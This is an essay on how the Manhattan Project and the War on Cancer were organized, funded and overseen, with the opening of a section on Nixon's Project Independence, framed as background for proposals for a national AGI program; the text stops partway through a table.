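# Calls for a "Manhattan Project": how past national crash programs were run, what they delivered, and what that implies for AGI

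## How the Manhattan Project was run, and what people mean by a new one

The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US Army ran it from 1942, together with university scientists and some of the country's largest industrial firms, at new sites in Tennessee, Washington State and New Mexico. It cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars. The first bomb exploded in a test on 16 July 1945. In August, American aircraft dropped one bomb on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki, and Japan surrendered within days.

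Since the 1970s, American politicians, officials and scientists have asked for "a Manhattan Project" for cancer, energy, fusion, climate change, roadside bombs, vaccines and, most recently, artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all cognitive tasks. Below, a *call* is a public proposal that cites the Manhattan Project as the model for reaching a national goal. A call asks for a *crash program*, which is a government effort to reach a stated technical goal by a deadline, with extra money and special authority. A *national AGI project* would be a program in which the US government directs, funds or owns the development of AGI.

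The organization that produced the atomic bomb took three years to take the form people remember. It was stranger than the picture behind most calls for a new Manhattan Project, which is of brilliant scientists, open budgets and a race against time.

### Three years of committees

In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with help from the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible. He added that he believed Germany was backing such research. Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist and friend of the president, made the case to Roosevelt in person on 11 October. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's official history, describes Roosevelt's response as quick but cautious. Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, director of the National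 Bureau of Standards, and it met on 21 October.

In a report on 1 November 1939, the committee asked for four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. Roosevelt read the report and, according to the Nuclear Museum, wanted to keep it on file, where it stayed for several months. The first funding, $6,000 for chain-reaction experiments at Columbia University, came in February 1940, half from the Army and half from the Navy. In April, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*, Briggs and his colleagues were willing to proceed only on a small scale, a step or two at a time.

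Vannevar Bush, a science administrator who headed the Carnegie Institution, sponsored the uranium work and had access to the president. In June 1940 he won Roosevelt's approval in less than ten minutes for a National Defense Research Committee, which absorbed the work. The committee could fund research but had no power to develop and procure weapons, so a year later Bush obtained a stronger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, and reported to Roosevelt directly. Two reviews by the National Academy of Sciences failed to give him evidence that a bomb could matter in the war. A British panel code-named MAUD provided it in July 1941, estimating that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry, and that one could be ready in about two years.

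Roosevelt let Bush find out whether a bomb was possible and at what cost, but forbade him to start production without further permission. He restricted policy to a small group, which *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (Bush, 1942) lists as the vice president, the secretary of war, the Army chief of staff, the Harvard president James Conant and Bush himself. Approvals were informal. In January 1942 Roosevelt returned a key report with a handwritten "OK" and advised Bush to keep it in his own safe. By that spring, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, the problem had changed from too little money and no deadlines to a clear goal, plenty of money and too little time.

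Bush then brought in the Army Corps of Engineers, which knew how to build factories. In June 1942 the Corps took over process development, engineering design, materials and sites, and got about $54 million of the proposed 1943 budget, while the scientists kept some $30 million for university research and pilot plants. The arrangement began badly. Colonel James Marshall, who set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August, knew no nuclear physics and put off buying a production site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted at once. Nobody was responsible for settling disputes between the Army and the scientists. On 17 September the Army put Colonel Leslie Groves, who had built the Pentagon, in charge of the whole effort, and within two days he had moved to buy the site.

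### What Groves controlled

Groves had what can be called *unified command*, in which one official or agency has power over a program's budget, staff, contractors and technical choices. *Lessons of the Manhattan Project* (Norris 2008), a talk to a National Academies committee that was considering a study of crash programs, describes how he used that power. Groves kept his Washington office small, did most business by telephone or face to face, and did not base decisions on staff studies or committee reports. A Military Policy Committee oversaw him, but he sat on it himself, with Bush, an admiral and another general.

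Norris thought that if the project's success had a secret, it was the culture of the Corps of Engineers, whose officers were used to very large projects. Groves had just overseen more than $8 billion of Army construction, four times what the bomb would cost. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the same Corps had moved slowly under Marshall only weeks before Groves took over. Groves himself put more weight on the leader in a list of rules he drew up in 1958, when the United States was rushing to build ballistic missiles. He wanted one man with absolute authority, outside the White House, with a simply defined mission and a small advisory committee. He also wanted that man to use existing government organizations and qualified private firms wherever possible, a rule that people who now call for a Manhattan Project under a new agency tend to overlook.

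Private firms needed persuading. Groves wanted the chemical company DuPont to build and run the plutonium works, but its managers said nobody yet knew whether a chain reaction would work, and they thought mass production of plutonium by 1945 was unlikely. Groves appealed to their patriotism and to the president's interest in the project. The government also took on the risk. In December 1942 Bush, writing for the Military Policy Committee in the *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), asked Roosevelt to let the Army pay all expenses under such contracts and protect the contractor against any loss, including claims for deaths and property damage. He was concerned about grave hazards, including a very slight chance of an accident that would destroy all life over a large area. The same concern is why the plutonium plant was kept away from Knoxville, Tennessee,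 and eventually built at remote Hanford in Washington State.

The project's technical choices were also expensive. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, or plutonium, which had to be made in a nuclear reactor (then called a "pile"). By May 1942 the project had three candidate methods for separating the uranium and one for making plutonium. Its scientific leaders could not tell which would work best, so they recommended all four. According to the Nuclear Museum, Conant did so more out of despair at the lack of consensus than out of enthusiasm. Roosevelt's only key question was "Do you have the money?"

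That November the leadership dropped one method, the centrifuge, and decided to build full-scale plants for the other three without waiting for pilot plants. On 1 December Groves told DuPont to begin designing and building the plutonium factories. No one had shown that the basic process worked until the next day, when the physicist Enrico Fermi achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago.

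Research, development and production then ran side by side. Workers had almost finished equipping a new factory to make the porous barriers needed for one separation method when Groves decided that another design was better, so they stripped out the machines and installed new ones. Every method the project carried through to a plant, including a fourth route for uranium added later, eventually contributed to the bombs. Norris warned against copying this overlap between stages without thought. Congressional committees in the Cold War called it "concurrency" and blamed it for wasting billions of dollars on defective planes, missiles and tanks.

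The project needed more than money to get steel, copper and machine tools that other war factories had already claimed. The War Production Board gave orders priority ratings, and suppliers had to fill higher-rated orders first. On 19 September 1942 Groves brought the board's head, Donald Nelson, a letter to sign that granted the project the top rating, AAA. Nelson resisted, and according to the Department of Energy, Groves said he would go to Roosevelt. A week later the project had formal authority to assign AAA ratings itself.

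Groves's organization used that power selectively. According to the Manhattan District's own history of the priorities program (1947), the project's basic rating stayed level with other war construction so as not to attract attention. It was AA-3 in July 1942 and reached AA-1 only in July 1944. AAA was reserved for critical orders that would otherwise have come too late. In the Nuclear Museum's *James B. Conant's Interview*, recorded in 1965, Conant called the AAA rating one of the project's turning points. The modern equivalent is the *DX rating*, the highest US priority rating for defense contracts, which requires suppliers to fill those orders first.

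### Money that Congress did not see

American programs normally depend on two acts of Congress. An *authorization* sets the sum that a law permits, and an *appropriation* then provides the money, usually year by year, though it can fall far short of the authorized sum. The bomb project began outside this system. Its first $85 million came from construction funds that the Army already controlled. When Bush needed $315 million more, he told Roosevelt in December 1942 that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" and asked for money that the president could spend at his discretion. Bush also worried that no committee would believe the bomb was anything but science fiction, as the historian of nuclear secrecy Alex Wellerstein found in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011).

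Members of Congress noticed the spending anyway. Senator Harry Truman spent years trying to audit the project before he became vice president, and Representative Albert Engel threatened to raise it on the House floor. The War Department turned away such inquiries and eventually told a few members about the project so that they could pass the funds and quiet their colleagues. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the Army what amounted to a blank check while remaining "completely in the dark," according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009).

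Gosling considers the secrecy an overwhelming advantage for management, because Groves could make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics and knew the money would come as long as the White House backed him. Secrecy also hid a large overrun. The lower of the two early estimates in circulation, about $148 million, was for a program that would run from 1942 to 1944. The higher one, which Bush gave in December 1942, was "of the order of" $400 million for the whole effort, including building the plants, buying the raw materials and operating the plants until they yielded a usable bomb. (Gosling gives $500 million for this estimate, but the original document has $400 million.) Bush warned that too much was unknown for an exact figure. He said the total had risen since June because the physicists now thought a good bomb would need about 25 kilograms of material, up from 5 to 10, and because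 nobody had been able to narrow the four methods to one or two.

Bush's estimate was least accurate on construction. The table compares his figures with the plant costs in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013), which come from the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission.

| Plant | Estimate, December 1942 | Plant cost through 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion (uranium) | $150 million | $458 million |
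| Plutonium production | $100 million | $340 million |
| Electromagnetic (uranium) | $10 million | $301 million |
| Heavy water | $20 million | $16 million |

The electromagnetic plant exceeded its estimate by the most, partly because the plan changed. Bush's committee had estimated the cost of a small unit that would make 100 grams a day, which it already expected to enlarge. The other two big plants still cost about three times their estimates. Total spending reached $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, and $2.2 billion through 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those totals are roughly five times Bush's estimate and thirteen to fifteen times the earlier one.

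Los Alamos, the laboratory people associate with the bomb, received only 4% of the money. Oak Ridge, the uranium complex in Tennessee, received 63%, and Hanford received 21%. Wellerstein attributes about 80% of the cost to making the explosive material. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the design work at Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." Employment peaked at around 125,000 people in June 1944, nearly one American in a thousand, and most of them did not know what they were making.

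The Manhattan Project was smaller relative to the economy than its reputation suggests. The Congressional Research Service estimates that it took 1% of federal outlays and 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP) in its peak year, compared with 2.2% and 0.4% for the later Apollo moon program. The Manhattan Project's shares are rough, because the Service dates its peak to 1946 and Brookings dates it to 1944. Brookings also found that the United States spent about three times as much on tanks during the war as on the bomb.

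The Army lost control of the atomic program soon after the war. A small Interim Committee, which the secretary of war appointed in May 1945 to consider postwar policy, backed a bill that would have kept atomic energy under insulated, largely military management. Congress rejected it almost immediately. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the Manhattan District's activities at the end of that year. By then the expensive wartime plants were in decline, and the crash program had left no settled plan for the industry it had built. The American nuclear program languished until the late 1940s.

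### What callers ask for and what they leave out

Wellerstein has kept a daily news alert for the phrase "Manhattan Project," and it turns up a new call for one almost every day. *Do We Want Another Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2012) summarizes what the callers seem to want, which is to gather all the experts on a subject, give them nearly unlimited resources to follow every lead, and expect good results in three to five years.

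Wellerstein's list of what they leave out is longer. The project was a gamble that was unlikely to succeed, and it drew resources away from other war work. The Americans began it out of fear of a German bomb, but Germany never mounted a real production program, and the target became Japan. Even then, the project's leaders had invested so much that nobody at the top could seriously ask whether to stop. No outsider audited the work. A deliberately small circle made the long-term plans and kept dissent away from anyone who might have acted on it. After the goal was met, the nuclear complex eventually grew to several times the size anyone had guessed during the war. Wellerstein also notes that a public call for a new Manhattan Project is close to a contradiction in terms, since Groves's security officers would have silenced anyone who called for the first one.

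Wellerstein argues that even if those who call for a new Manhattan Project don't mean any of this, the vague metaphor still misleads people about what happens when a government pours nearly unlimited money into one field. He is more persuasive about the difficulty of stopping a large program and the temptation to skip outside review under time pressure, which could arise in any field, than about secrecy and destructive power. A cancer program has no need to hide from Congress, and its success would not destroy a city.

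The habit of invoking the project is fairly recent. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, charted the phrases "a Manhattan Project for" and "a new Manhattan Project" in Google's collection of digitized American books. Both were rare during the Cold War and became more frequent only after the Soviet Union fell. The chart does not separate advocates from critics, and books are a poor guide to speeches and bills, so it shows when the phrases caught on but little about how many serious proposals were made.

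Wellerstein's "long odds" are hard to reconcile with another common criticism of the comparison, that the bomb was a safer scientific bet than the projects now compared with it. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar argued this in Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*. He noted that physicists had worked out the essentials of fission theory by about the summer of 1942, and that most of what remained was engineering and practical chemistry. A program to map the brain has no such theory to build on. It is closer to the small-scale nuclear physics of the 1930s, which a general could not have run to a deadline.

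Bush's December 1942 report suggests that both men are right about different things. The science was fairly secure, but it was uncertain whether factories could produce bombs on schedule. The physicists Bush cited put the probability that uranium-235 would explode at at least 95%. Bush saw only an extremely small chance of producing bombs at the desired rate before June 1944, but a good chance by the middle of 1945.

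### Seven questions for each case

The Congressional Research Service wrote its 2009 comparison for Congress, which was then debating a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence." The four criteria it used also apply well outside energy.

*Funding* covers how much money a program gets and for how long, which often depends on the gap between the sums authorized and the sums appropriated. *Threat* is the danger that makes politicians willing to pay, and it does not have to be accurate. Bush told Roosevelt in 1942 that Germany might be as much as a year ahead, but admitted in the same report that he had almost no real information. *Goal clarity* was easy for the bomb and the moon landing because anyone could see whether they had been achieved. Broader aims need an *outcome measure*, a figure that shows whether the problem shrank rather than how much money was spent or how many projects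 began. The last criterion is the *customer*. With the *government as buyer*, the state itself uses or purchases the result, which therefore does not have to compete on price. The Army wanted the bomb at almost any cost, while federal energy research, the Service's analysts observed, had to satisfy a private market and several conflicting goals at once.

The history above points to three further questions. The first is *authority*, or whether anybody holds unified command or several agencies must agree before construction can start. The second is *technical readiness*, or whether the science is settled enough that the remaining work is mainly engineering and production. The third is *oversight*. Groves worked almost without it, but a peacetime program that spends public money openly cannot, so the question is who checks the spending and whether that person can change anything.

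The American programs examined below, from the War on Cancer to COVID-19 vaccines, were chosen because politicians, officials or scientists held up the Manhattan Project as their model, and because each shows one of these working parts unusually clearly. This selection favors hard problems, since people reach for the slogan when ordinary effort has failed, so a poor result may reflect the problem more than how the government approached it. The way people remember programs adds to this bias. Apollo met its goal and is famous under its own name. The Human Genome Project, which joined government laboratories, universities and companies, also did without the slogan, and Wellerstein considers it a better model for many purposes. He also observes that the War on Cancer looks like a failure because cancer still kills so many people, although doctors can now treat a number of cancers and the program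 taught researchers a great deal.

The Manhattan Project is also a selected case, since several countries looked into atomic weapons during the war and only the American effort produced one before it ended. Norris urged the National Academies to study crash programs that had failed along with those that had worked. Even then, counting the successes and failures among programs promoted as a new Manhattan Project would not give the odds for the next one. The cases are better evidence on narrower questions, such as what happened to a program when its director could not control the budget, or when the only buyers were private companies and the price of oil fell.

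## Who is put in charge: the War on Cancer

In December 1970 a panel of doctors, scientists and business leaders asked the US Senate to create an agency with a single mission, "the conquest of cancer at the earliest possible time." The agency would have absorbed the National Cancer Institute, which was and still is part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal government's medical research organization. A year later Congress passed the National Cancer Act of 1971, which began the War on Cancer. The act gave the institute more money and considerable independence but kept it inside NIH, and nobody in cancer research ever got the kind of authority that Groves had over the atomic bomb project.

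*Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977) traces how this compromise came about, using congressional records and more than sixty interviews. Rettig concluded that a small group of private citizens had largely set the terms of the debate before Congress took it up.

### Lasker's campaign

Mary Lasker, a philanthropist whose husband, the advertising executive Albert Lasker, had died of cancer in 1952, led the group. For years she and her allies had helped persuade Congress to give NIH more than presidents asked for. NIH's budget grew almost sevenfold in the ten years to fiscal 1967, when it reached $1.4 billion. Then growth slowed sharply, and the National Cancer Institute's budget stayed at around $185 million a year. Lasker also lost her two most powerful friends in Congress when one died and the other retired.

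Lasker found a new strategy in *Cure for Cancer: A National Goal*, a 1968 book by the physician Solomon Garb. Garb took the space program as his model and argued that money could buy scientific talent, that a clearly defined goal helped, and that an independent agency reporting to the president had great advantages over one inside a department. In December 1969, a committee that Garb co-chaired, which shared an address with Lasker's foundation, bought a full-page ad in the New York Times that announced, "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." The ad suggested doing so by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. Both houses of Congress unanimously adopted that target in the summer of 1970. According to Rettig, nobody in Congress, the National Cancer Institute or the American Cancer Society called the deadline preposterous, and the scientific community was silent too.

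Senator Ralph Yarborough of Texas sponsored the Panel of Consultants on the Conquest of Cancer, which began work in June 1970. He later said he had been thinking of how the United States got nuclear fission before its wartime enemies and how NASA got ahead of the Soviet Union. Lasker had a large say in choosing the members. Half were doctors and scientists, and the other half included several prominent Republican businessmen, whose presence would make it harder for the Nixon administration to object. The chairman, Benno Schmidt, ran a New York investment firm. The staff director, Robert Sweek, came from the Atomic Energy Commission, where he had managed a nuclear reactor program.

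The panel called for a National Cancer Authority outside NIH, a comprehensive national plan, and much more money. The budget would rise from $230 million in fiscal 1971 to $400 million in fiscal 1972, and then by $100 million to $150 million a year until it reached $800 million to $1 billion in fiscal 1976. To support the case for a new agency, the panel noted that the government had sometimes given top-priority scientific projects to independent agencies, with considerable success. Readers understood this to mean the Manhattan Project and NASA.

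Schmidt counted six officials above the director of the National Cancer Institute, from NIH's deputy director for science up to the secretary of health, education and welfare. The institute's managers complained that scientists from other institutes controlled their staff's promotions, that contracts needed several signatures from NIH's central office, and that hiring senior people took so long that good candidates gave up. These problems were real but fairly small, and NIH was already handing over the power to sign contracts. The panel's larger complaint was that NIH's leaders divided money according to what they thought best for medical science as a whole. It wanted cancer funded without being weighed against other research.

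Even the panel had doubts about moving the cancer program out of NIH, and only five members favored the idea when they discussed it in September 1970. Schmidt then tried to persuade the scientists, Lasker tried to persuade her friends, and the panel agreed to reach unanimity instead of voting. It never consulted the leaders of NIH or of the department above it. Senators later cited the panel's unanimity as a reason to support the new agency, but it was weaker evidence than it looked. In March 1971 Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate and the panel's best-known scientist, withdrew his support for separation.

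Yarborough had lost his seat by the time the panel reported, and Senator Edward Kennedy took over the Senate's health subcommittee. Kennedy was a possible opponent for Nixon in the 1972 election, and the White House did not want him to lead on such a popular issue. In his State of the Union address on 22 January 1971, Nixon asked for an extra $100 million to find a cure. He said the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon" should now be directed at cancer.

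Nixon did not endorse a separate agency, however, and his administration qualified the comparison within a month. His science adviser, Edward David, told medical educators in February that the administration did not believe in "an AEC [Atomic Energy Commission] or NASA for cancer." A few days later Nixon explained the comparison's main flaw to Congress. The space program had needed no new theoretical breakthroughs, he said, but most medical research still did, and money often could not force them.

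### Directed research and investigator-led research

The argument over the agency reflected an older one about who should decide what scientists study. In *investigator-led research*, scientists propose their own projects, other scientists judge the proposals (peer review), and the best win grants. In *directed research*, an agency's staff choose the lines of work and pay laboratories to pursue them, usually under contract. The National Cancer Institute had used contracts since the 1950s to develop cancer drugs, and later to look for viruses that cause leukemia and study cancer-causing chemicals.

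Both sides could find examples in the Second World War. In 1945 a medical committee reported to Vannevar Bush on how the government should support research after the war. Rettig cites antimalarial drugs as an example of the coordinated attack the committee had in mind, and penicillin as an example of what fundamental research could produce. The committee preferred fundamental research. "Discovery cannot be achieved by directive," it wrote, and most academic scientists still agreed in 1971.

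Lasker and her allies thought patients could not wait for complete scientific understanding. Sidney Farber, a Boston doctor who had pioneered drug treatment for childhood leukemia, told the Senate that about a third of cancer patients were being cured. He thought half could be if every patient had the diagnosis and treatment available at the best centers. This was a good argument for spreading existing treatments, which did not depend on knowing what causes cancer, but a weaker one for putting one official in charge of discovering new treatments.

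Most biomedical scientists opposed moving cancer research to its own agency, partly because it depended on the rest of biology. John Cooper, who led the Association of American Medical Colleges, told Kennedy's subcommittee in March 1971 that knowledge of cancer had come from advances across many fields, and that nobody yet had the kind of understanding on which the Manhattan Project had been built. A separate agency could cut cancer researchers off from the virologists, geneticists and immunologists whose work they needed.

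NIH's director, Robert Marston, argued that directing research too early could waste money. A senator asked him whether the country would have conquered cancer if it had started ten years earlier with an effort and budget like the moon program's. Marston said absolutely not, because "we would have chosen the wrong places to put the money." He and his colleagues believed that virology had since become one of the most promising fields, which few people would have predicted in 1961.

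Scientists also feared that NIH would break up as advocates for other diseases demanded agencies of their own. At the same hearings, the American Heart Association's medical director testified that the association would choose a separate authority for heart disease if it had the chance. James Shannon, who had run NIH for thirteen years, warned in a letter that "uncritical zealots," advertising experts and empire builders would end up setting research priorities.

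The opposition was partly self-interested. Kennedy pointed out that medical schools had received $770 million from the federal government in fiscal 1969, including $540 million for research. Cooper conceded that the bill itself did not threaten basic research, though the way officials ran the agency might. But the scientists' central objection did not depend on their motives. If nobody knew which line of research would lead to a cure, a director with more power would have no better basis for choosing one.

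Schmidt replied that the comparison with the space program was about organization, not science. He said cancer research needed the same independence in planning, budgeting and judging its progress, and could have it without following a single scientific approach. This answered the claim that he wanted to engineer a cure, but it left unclear what the new authority would command. The panel's own scientific report listed 103 areas of promise across seven fields, whereas the bomb project's leaders in 1942 had only four production methods to choose from.

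The panel was also divided over directed research. One member told Rettig that "the staff was hot for a Manhattan Project" while the basic scientists were on the defensive, and that the panel had fudged the issue. The final report endorsed both central planning and generous use of grants, and asked for enough money to satisfy both camps. Schmidt chaired the hospital board at Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer center. The center's history, *Mission Possible?*, quotes him as saying in 1995 that fundamental research clearly had to come before cures. That view fits the report's compromise better than it fits the campaign's promise of a cure by 1976.

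### From a separate agency to a compromise

By the time of the March hearings, 52 senators had co-sponsored Kennedy's bill to create the authority. He told its opponents that they would have to prove it was unnecessary. The campaign lost some momentum that spring, but a column by the nationally syndicated advice columnist Ann Landers revived it in April. In May, under pressure from the public, the panel and Republican senators, the White House offered its own bill. By June the administration's bill had changed to suit the panel and Kennedy's subcommittee, though it kept the number it had when the Republican senator Peter Dominick introduced it. The Senate passed it 79 to 1 on 7 July.

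In the House, Representative Paul Rogers held four weeks of hearings, which gave the scientists a second chance. Rogers had concluded that opponents of the Senate bill could defeat it only by offering an alternative. His bill kept the National Cancer Institute inside NIH but let its budget request bypass NIH and the department. The House passed its bill 350 to 5 on 15 November. The Senate and House had therefore voted almost unanimously for different plans for who should be in charge. A conference committee settled on a compromise that left the institute in NIH, and Nixon signed it on 23 December. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Fifty Years of the National Cancer Act*, he said that Congress was now committed to providing "whatever is necessary" for the conquest of cancer.

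The institute still gained a great deal. The president would now appoint its director. Its budget request would go straight to the White House, and NIH and the department could comment on it but not change it. A new National Cancer Advisory Board, with 18 members appointed by the president, had much broader powers than the council it replaced. According to the National Cancer Institute, the act also provided for 15 new research centers, local cancer control programs and an international data bank. The centers were meant to combine research with treatment and to spread the best methods to other hospitals.

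The act also created the President's Cancer Panel, a three-member group that would report to the president on the program. A House Republican had proposed it late in the process as a compromise, and Congress held no hearings on it. Schmidt opposed the panel because he wanted the institute's director to have direct access to the president. He then became the panel's chairman and, in Rettig's judgment, the most powerful person in the program. In 1972, acting for the advisory board, he fired the institute's director, Carl Baker, and replaced him with the virologist Frank Rauscher.

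Schmidt was still far from having sole command of the program. The institute's staff ran it from day to day, and outside scientists continued to propose much of its research. The share of research money awarded through grants rose from 50% to 55% between 1972 and 1974, while the share spent through contracts fell. The national plan had even less effect than Schmidt on how decisions were made. About 250 scientists met in forty panels to help write it, and the work filled seven volumes. Rettig found that the plan helped explain the program to Congress and the public but hardly influenced how the institute managed its projects.

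The institute's largest experiment in directed research, the Virus Cancer Program, also ran into trouble. It looked for viruses that cause human cancer so that vaccines could be developed. In 1974 a committee under the biologist Norton Zinder reported that scientists knew too little about how the disease works to justify the comparison with polio. It also found that the program's officials dominated the review of contract proposals, and that some reviewers held such contracts or might compete for them. The committee was sure that the money would have produced more if laboratories had competed for it openly. The institute tightened its reviews and brought in outside advisers. Giving a few officials more control had made it easier for them to fund a favored group and harder for other scientists to correct them.

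### The money came

Congress gave the program most of what the panel had asked for. In the table below, the panel's figures after 1972 are calculated from the annual increases it proposed. The other columns are from Rettig. All amounts are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | Panel's request | Authorized | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 400 | 420 | 379 |
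| 1973 | 500–550 | 530 | 492 |
| 1974 | 600–700 | 640 | 527 |
| 1975 | 700–850 | 804 | 692 |
| 1976 | 800–1,000 | 899 | 762 |

Over the five years, Congress appropriated about $2.85 billion, which was 95% of the lower end of the panel's request and 87% of the authorized sum. The institute's annual budget more than tripled, from $233 million in fiscal 1971 to $762 million in fiscal 1976. High inflation made the real increase smaller, but lack of money is a poor explanation for the program's failure to cure cancer by 1976.

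The new structure was probably not the main reason for the increase. Nixon had asked for the extra $100 million before Congress passed any cancer bill, at a time when he opposed a separate agency. James Kelly, a former comptroller of the health department, said at the Senate hearings that he did not believe any agency could set its own budget, because the president and Congress would always decide. The bypass stopped NIH and the department from cutting the institute's request, but did not require the president or Congress to grant it.

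Other medical research did less well, although the act's supporters had said that cancer research should not gain at its expense. The National Cancer Institute's share of NIH's research money rose from 20% in fiscal 1971 to 35% in fiscal 1976. Funding for the institute that supported the most basic biology rose from $160 million to $187 million, which was a cut after inflation. The cancer program's leaders said they had wanted the rest of NIH to grow too, and that nobody could prove their program had taken its money. But once the cancer budget bypassed NIH, no official below the White House could weigh it against the needs of the other institutes.

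### What happened to cancer

By 1977 Schmidt sounded much like the people who had opposed him in 1971. He wrote in a report to the president that scientists were "profoundly ignorant about the real nature of cancer," and that nobody could say when it would be conquered or how much that would cost. He said that combining surgery, radiation and drugs had improved treatment, but that there had been no spectacular breakthroughs.

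The long-run figures are much better. According to the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026), the US death rate from cancer peaked in 1991 and had fallen 34% by 2023. The society estimates that the decline has averted 4.8 million deaths. It also reports that the five-year relative survival rate, which allows for deaths from other causes, was 70% for people diagnosed between 2015 and 2021, compared with about 50% in the mid-1970s. New cases of several cancers, including breast, prostate and pancreatic cancer, are still becoming more common.

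The number of cancer deaths is a poor guide to progress because the population has grown and aged. In 1970 Yarborough expected about 330,000 Americans to die of cancer in a year, and the society projects 626,140 deaths for 2026. The age-adjusted death rate, which removes most of that effect, rose from 112 per 100,000 people in 1930 to 130 in 1968 and kept rising for two decades after the act.

Survival rates can improve even if nobody lives longer. Suppose a man will die of cancer at 70 whatever his doctors do. If they find the cancer when he is 67, he does not survive five years from diagnosis. If a screening test finds it when he is 64, he counts as a five-year survivor. Screening can also find slow-growing tumors that would never have killed anyone, and counting the people who have them raises the survival rate too.

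Earlier diagnosis does not explain all the gains. *Cancer statistics, 2026*, the journal article behind the society's announcement, reports that five-year survival for cancers that had already spread to distant parts of the body doubled from 17% in the mid-1990s to 35%. Better scans may account for some of that, because they find small secondary tumors that doctors once missed and so move healthier patients into the advanced group. But survival for myeloma, a blood cancer with no routine screening, rose from 32% to 62%. Better treatment is the most likely reason for a change that large.

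The argument over which figure to use began early. In 1975 one critic used the National Cancer Institute's own data to argue that survival had barely improved since the 1950s. The institute accepted the data but said they gave only a partial account. A more influential attack, John Bailar and Elaine Smith's *Progress Against Cancer?*, appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1986. It argued that the best single measure was the age-adjusted death rate for all cancers combined, and that by this measure the country was losing the war. It called for research to shift from treatment to prevention. *Cancer Undefeated* (1997), by Bailar and Heather Gornik, found that the death rate was 6% higher in 1994 than in 1970, despite a 1% fall since 1991. It credited the recent improvement mainly to fewer people getting certain cancers and to earlier detection, and called the effect of new treatments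 largely disappointing.

Defenders of the program replied that lung cancer deaths, which reflected decades of past smoking, were hiding declines in other cancers and among younger people when all deaths were counted together. They also objected to treating prevention and treatment as rivals. Their point about lung cancer was fair as a description of treatment, but the program had promised to reduce the cancer problem as a whole, including lung cancer deaths. The death rate, Bailar's preferred measure, has kept falling since then and now shows substantial progress.

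Bailar's emphasis on prevention has held up well. *Cancer statistics, 2026* attributes the fall in deaths largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. In a 2024 study in JAMA Oncology, Katrina Goddard and colleagues modeled deaths from five common cancers between 1975 and 2020, and estimated that prevention and screening accounted for about eight in ten of the 5.9 million deaths averted. More than half of the averted deaths were from lung cancer, nearly all of them averted because people smoked less. The study left out leukemia, lymphoma and other cancers for which treatment has made a large difference, so it probably understates what treatment achieved overall. Even so, much of the decline came from changes in smoking that began before the act and did not depend on finding a cure.

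There is a better case for crediting the act with the advances in biology that followed. Craig Thompson, then president of Memorial Sloan Kettering, credits its funding with the tools of cell and molecular biology that made later treatments possible. He notes that within ten years of the act, Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop had discovered that normal cells contain genes that can cause cancer. The center is hardly a neutral judge, since it benefited from the act and its leaders helped write the proposal, and nobody knows how much of this work NIH would have funded anyway. If Thompson is right, the program succeeded largely through the fundamental research that its opponents had tried to protect.

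The slogan returned in 2016, when Vice President Joe Biden announced a "Cancer Moonshot." Thompson objected to the comparison with the space program for the same reason Nixon had in 1971. When Biden relaunched the program as president in 2022, his goal was to cut the cancer death rate by at least half within 25 years. This was much more modest than the 1970 campaigners' goal of a cure in six years, and unlike theirs, it included a figure that could be used to measure partial success.

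## What the goal is and who buys the result: Project Independence and synthetic fuels

Two years after signing the National Cancer Act, Nixon cited the atomic bomb and the moon landing again, this time to argue for an energy program. Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel in October 1973, and Arab oil producers had stopped selling to the United States because it sent Israel weapons. On 7 November, Nixon announced "Project Independence" on television. According to the official text, *Address given by Richard Nixon (7 November 1973)*, he asked Americans to pursue it "in the spirit of Apollo, with the determination of the Manhattan Project," and to finish by the end of the decade.

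Nixon said he had ordered far more money for Project Independence than the Manhattan Project had cost, and that it would need "unified direction." He concluded from both earlier programs that Americans do extraordinary things when they have a clear goal. Project Independence had no clear goal, and it had no guaranteed customer, as the bomb had in the Army. Drivers, homeowners and power companies would have to choose the new fuels over oil.

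### What "independence" meant

Nixon's definition of the goal kept changing. In the speech, he promised that by 1980 the country would have the *potential* to meet its energy needs without foreign sources. In his *Special Message to the Congress on the Energy Crisis* (1974), dated 23 January, the aim was to end significant dependence on "potentially insecure" foreign supplies, and he expected the country to keep importing oil as long as it was available at reasonable prices. A week later, in a State of the Union message reprinted in Virginia Tech's *How Will Historians Treat Richard Nixon?*, he said Americans must never again depend on foreign sources for their energy. By July, in his *Statement About Energy Conservation Efforts by the Federal Government* (1974), he had returned to a "capacity for self-sufficiency."

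Other officials had their own versions. Peter Grossman, an economist at Butler University and a persistent critic of American energy policy, collected several in *The Fantasy of Energy Independence* (The New Atlantis, 2023).

| Meaning of "independence" | Who used it | What it required |
|---|---|---|
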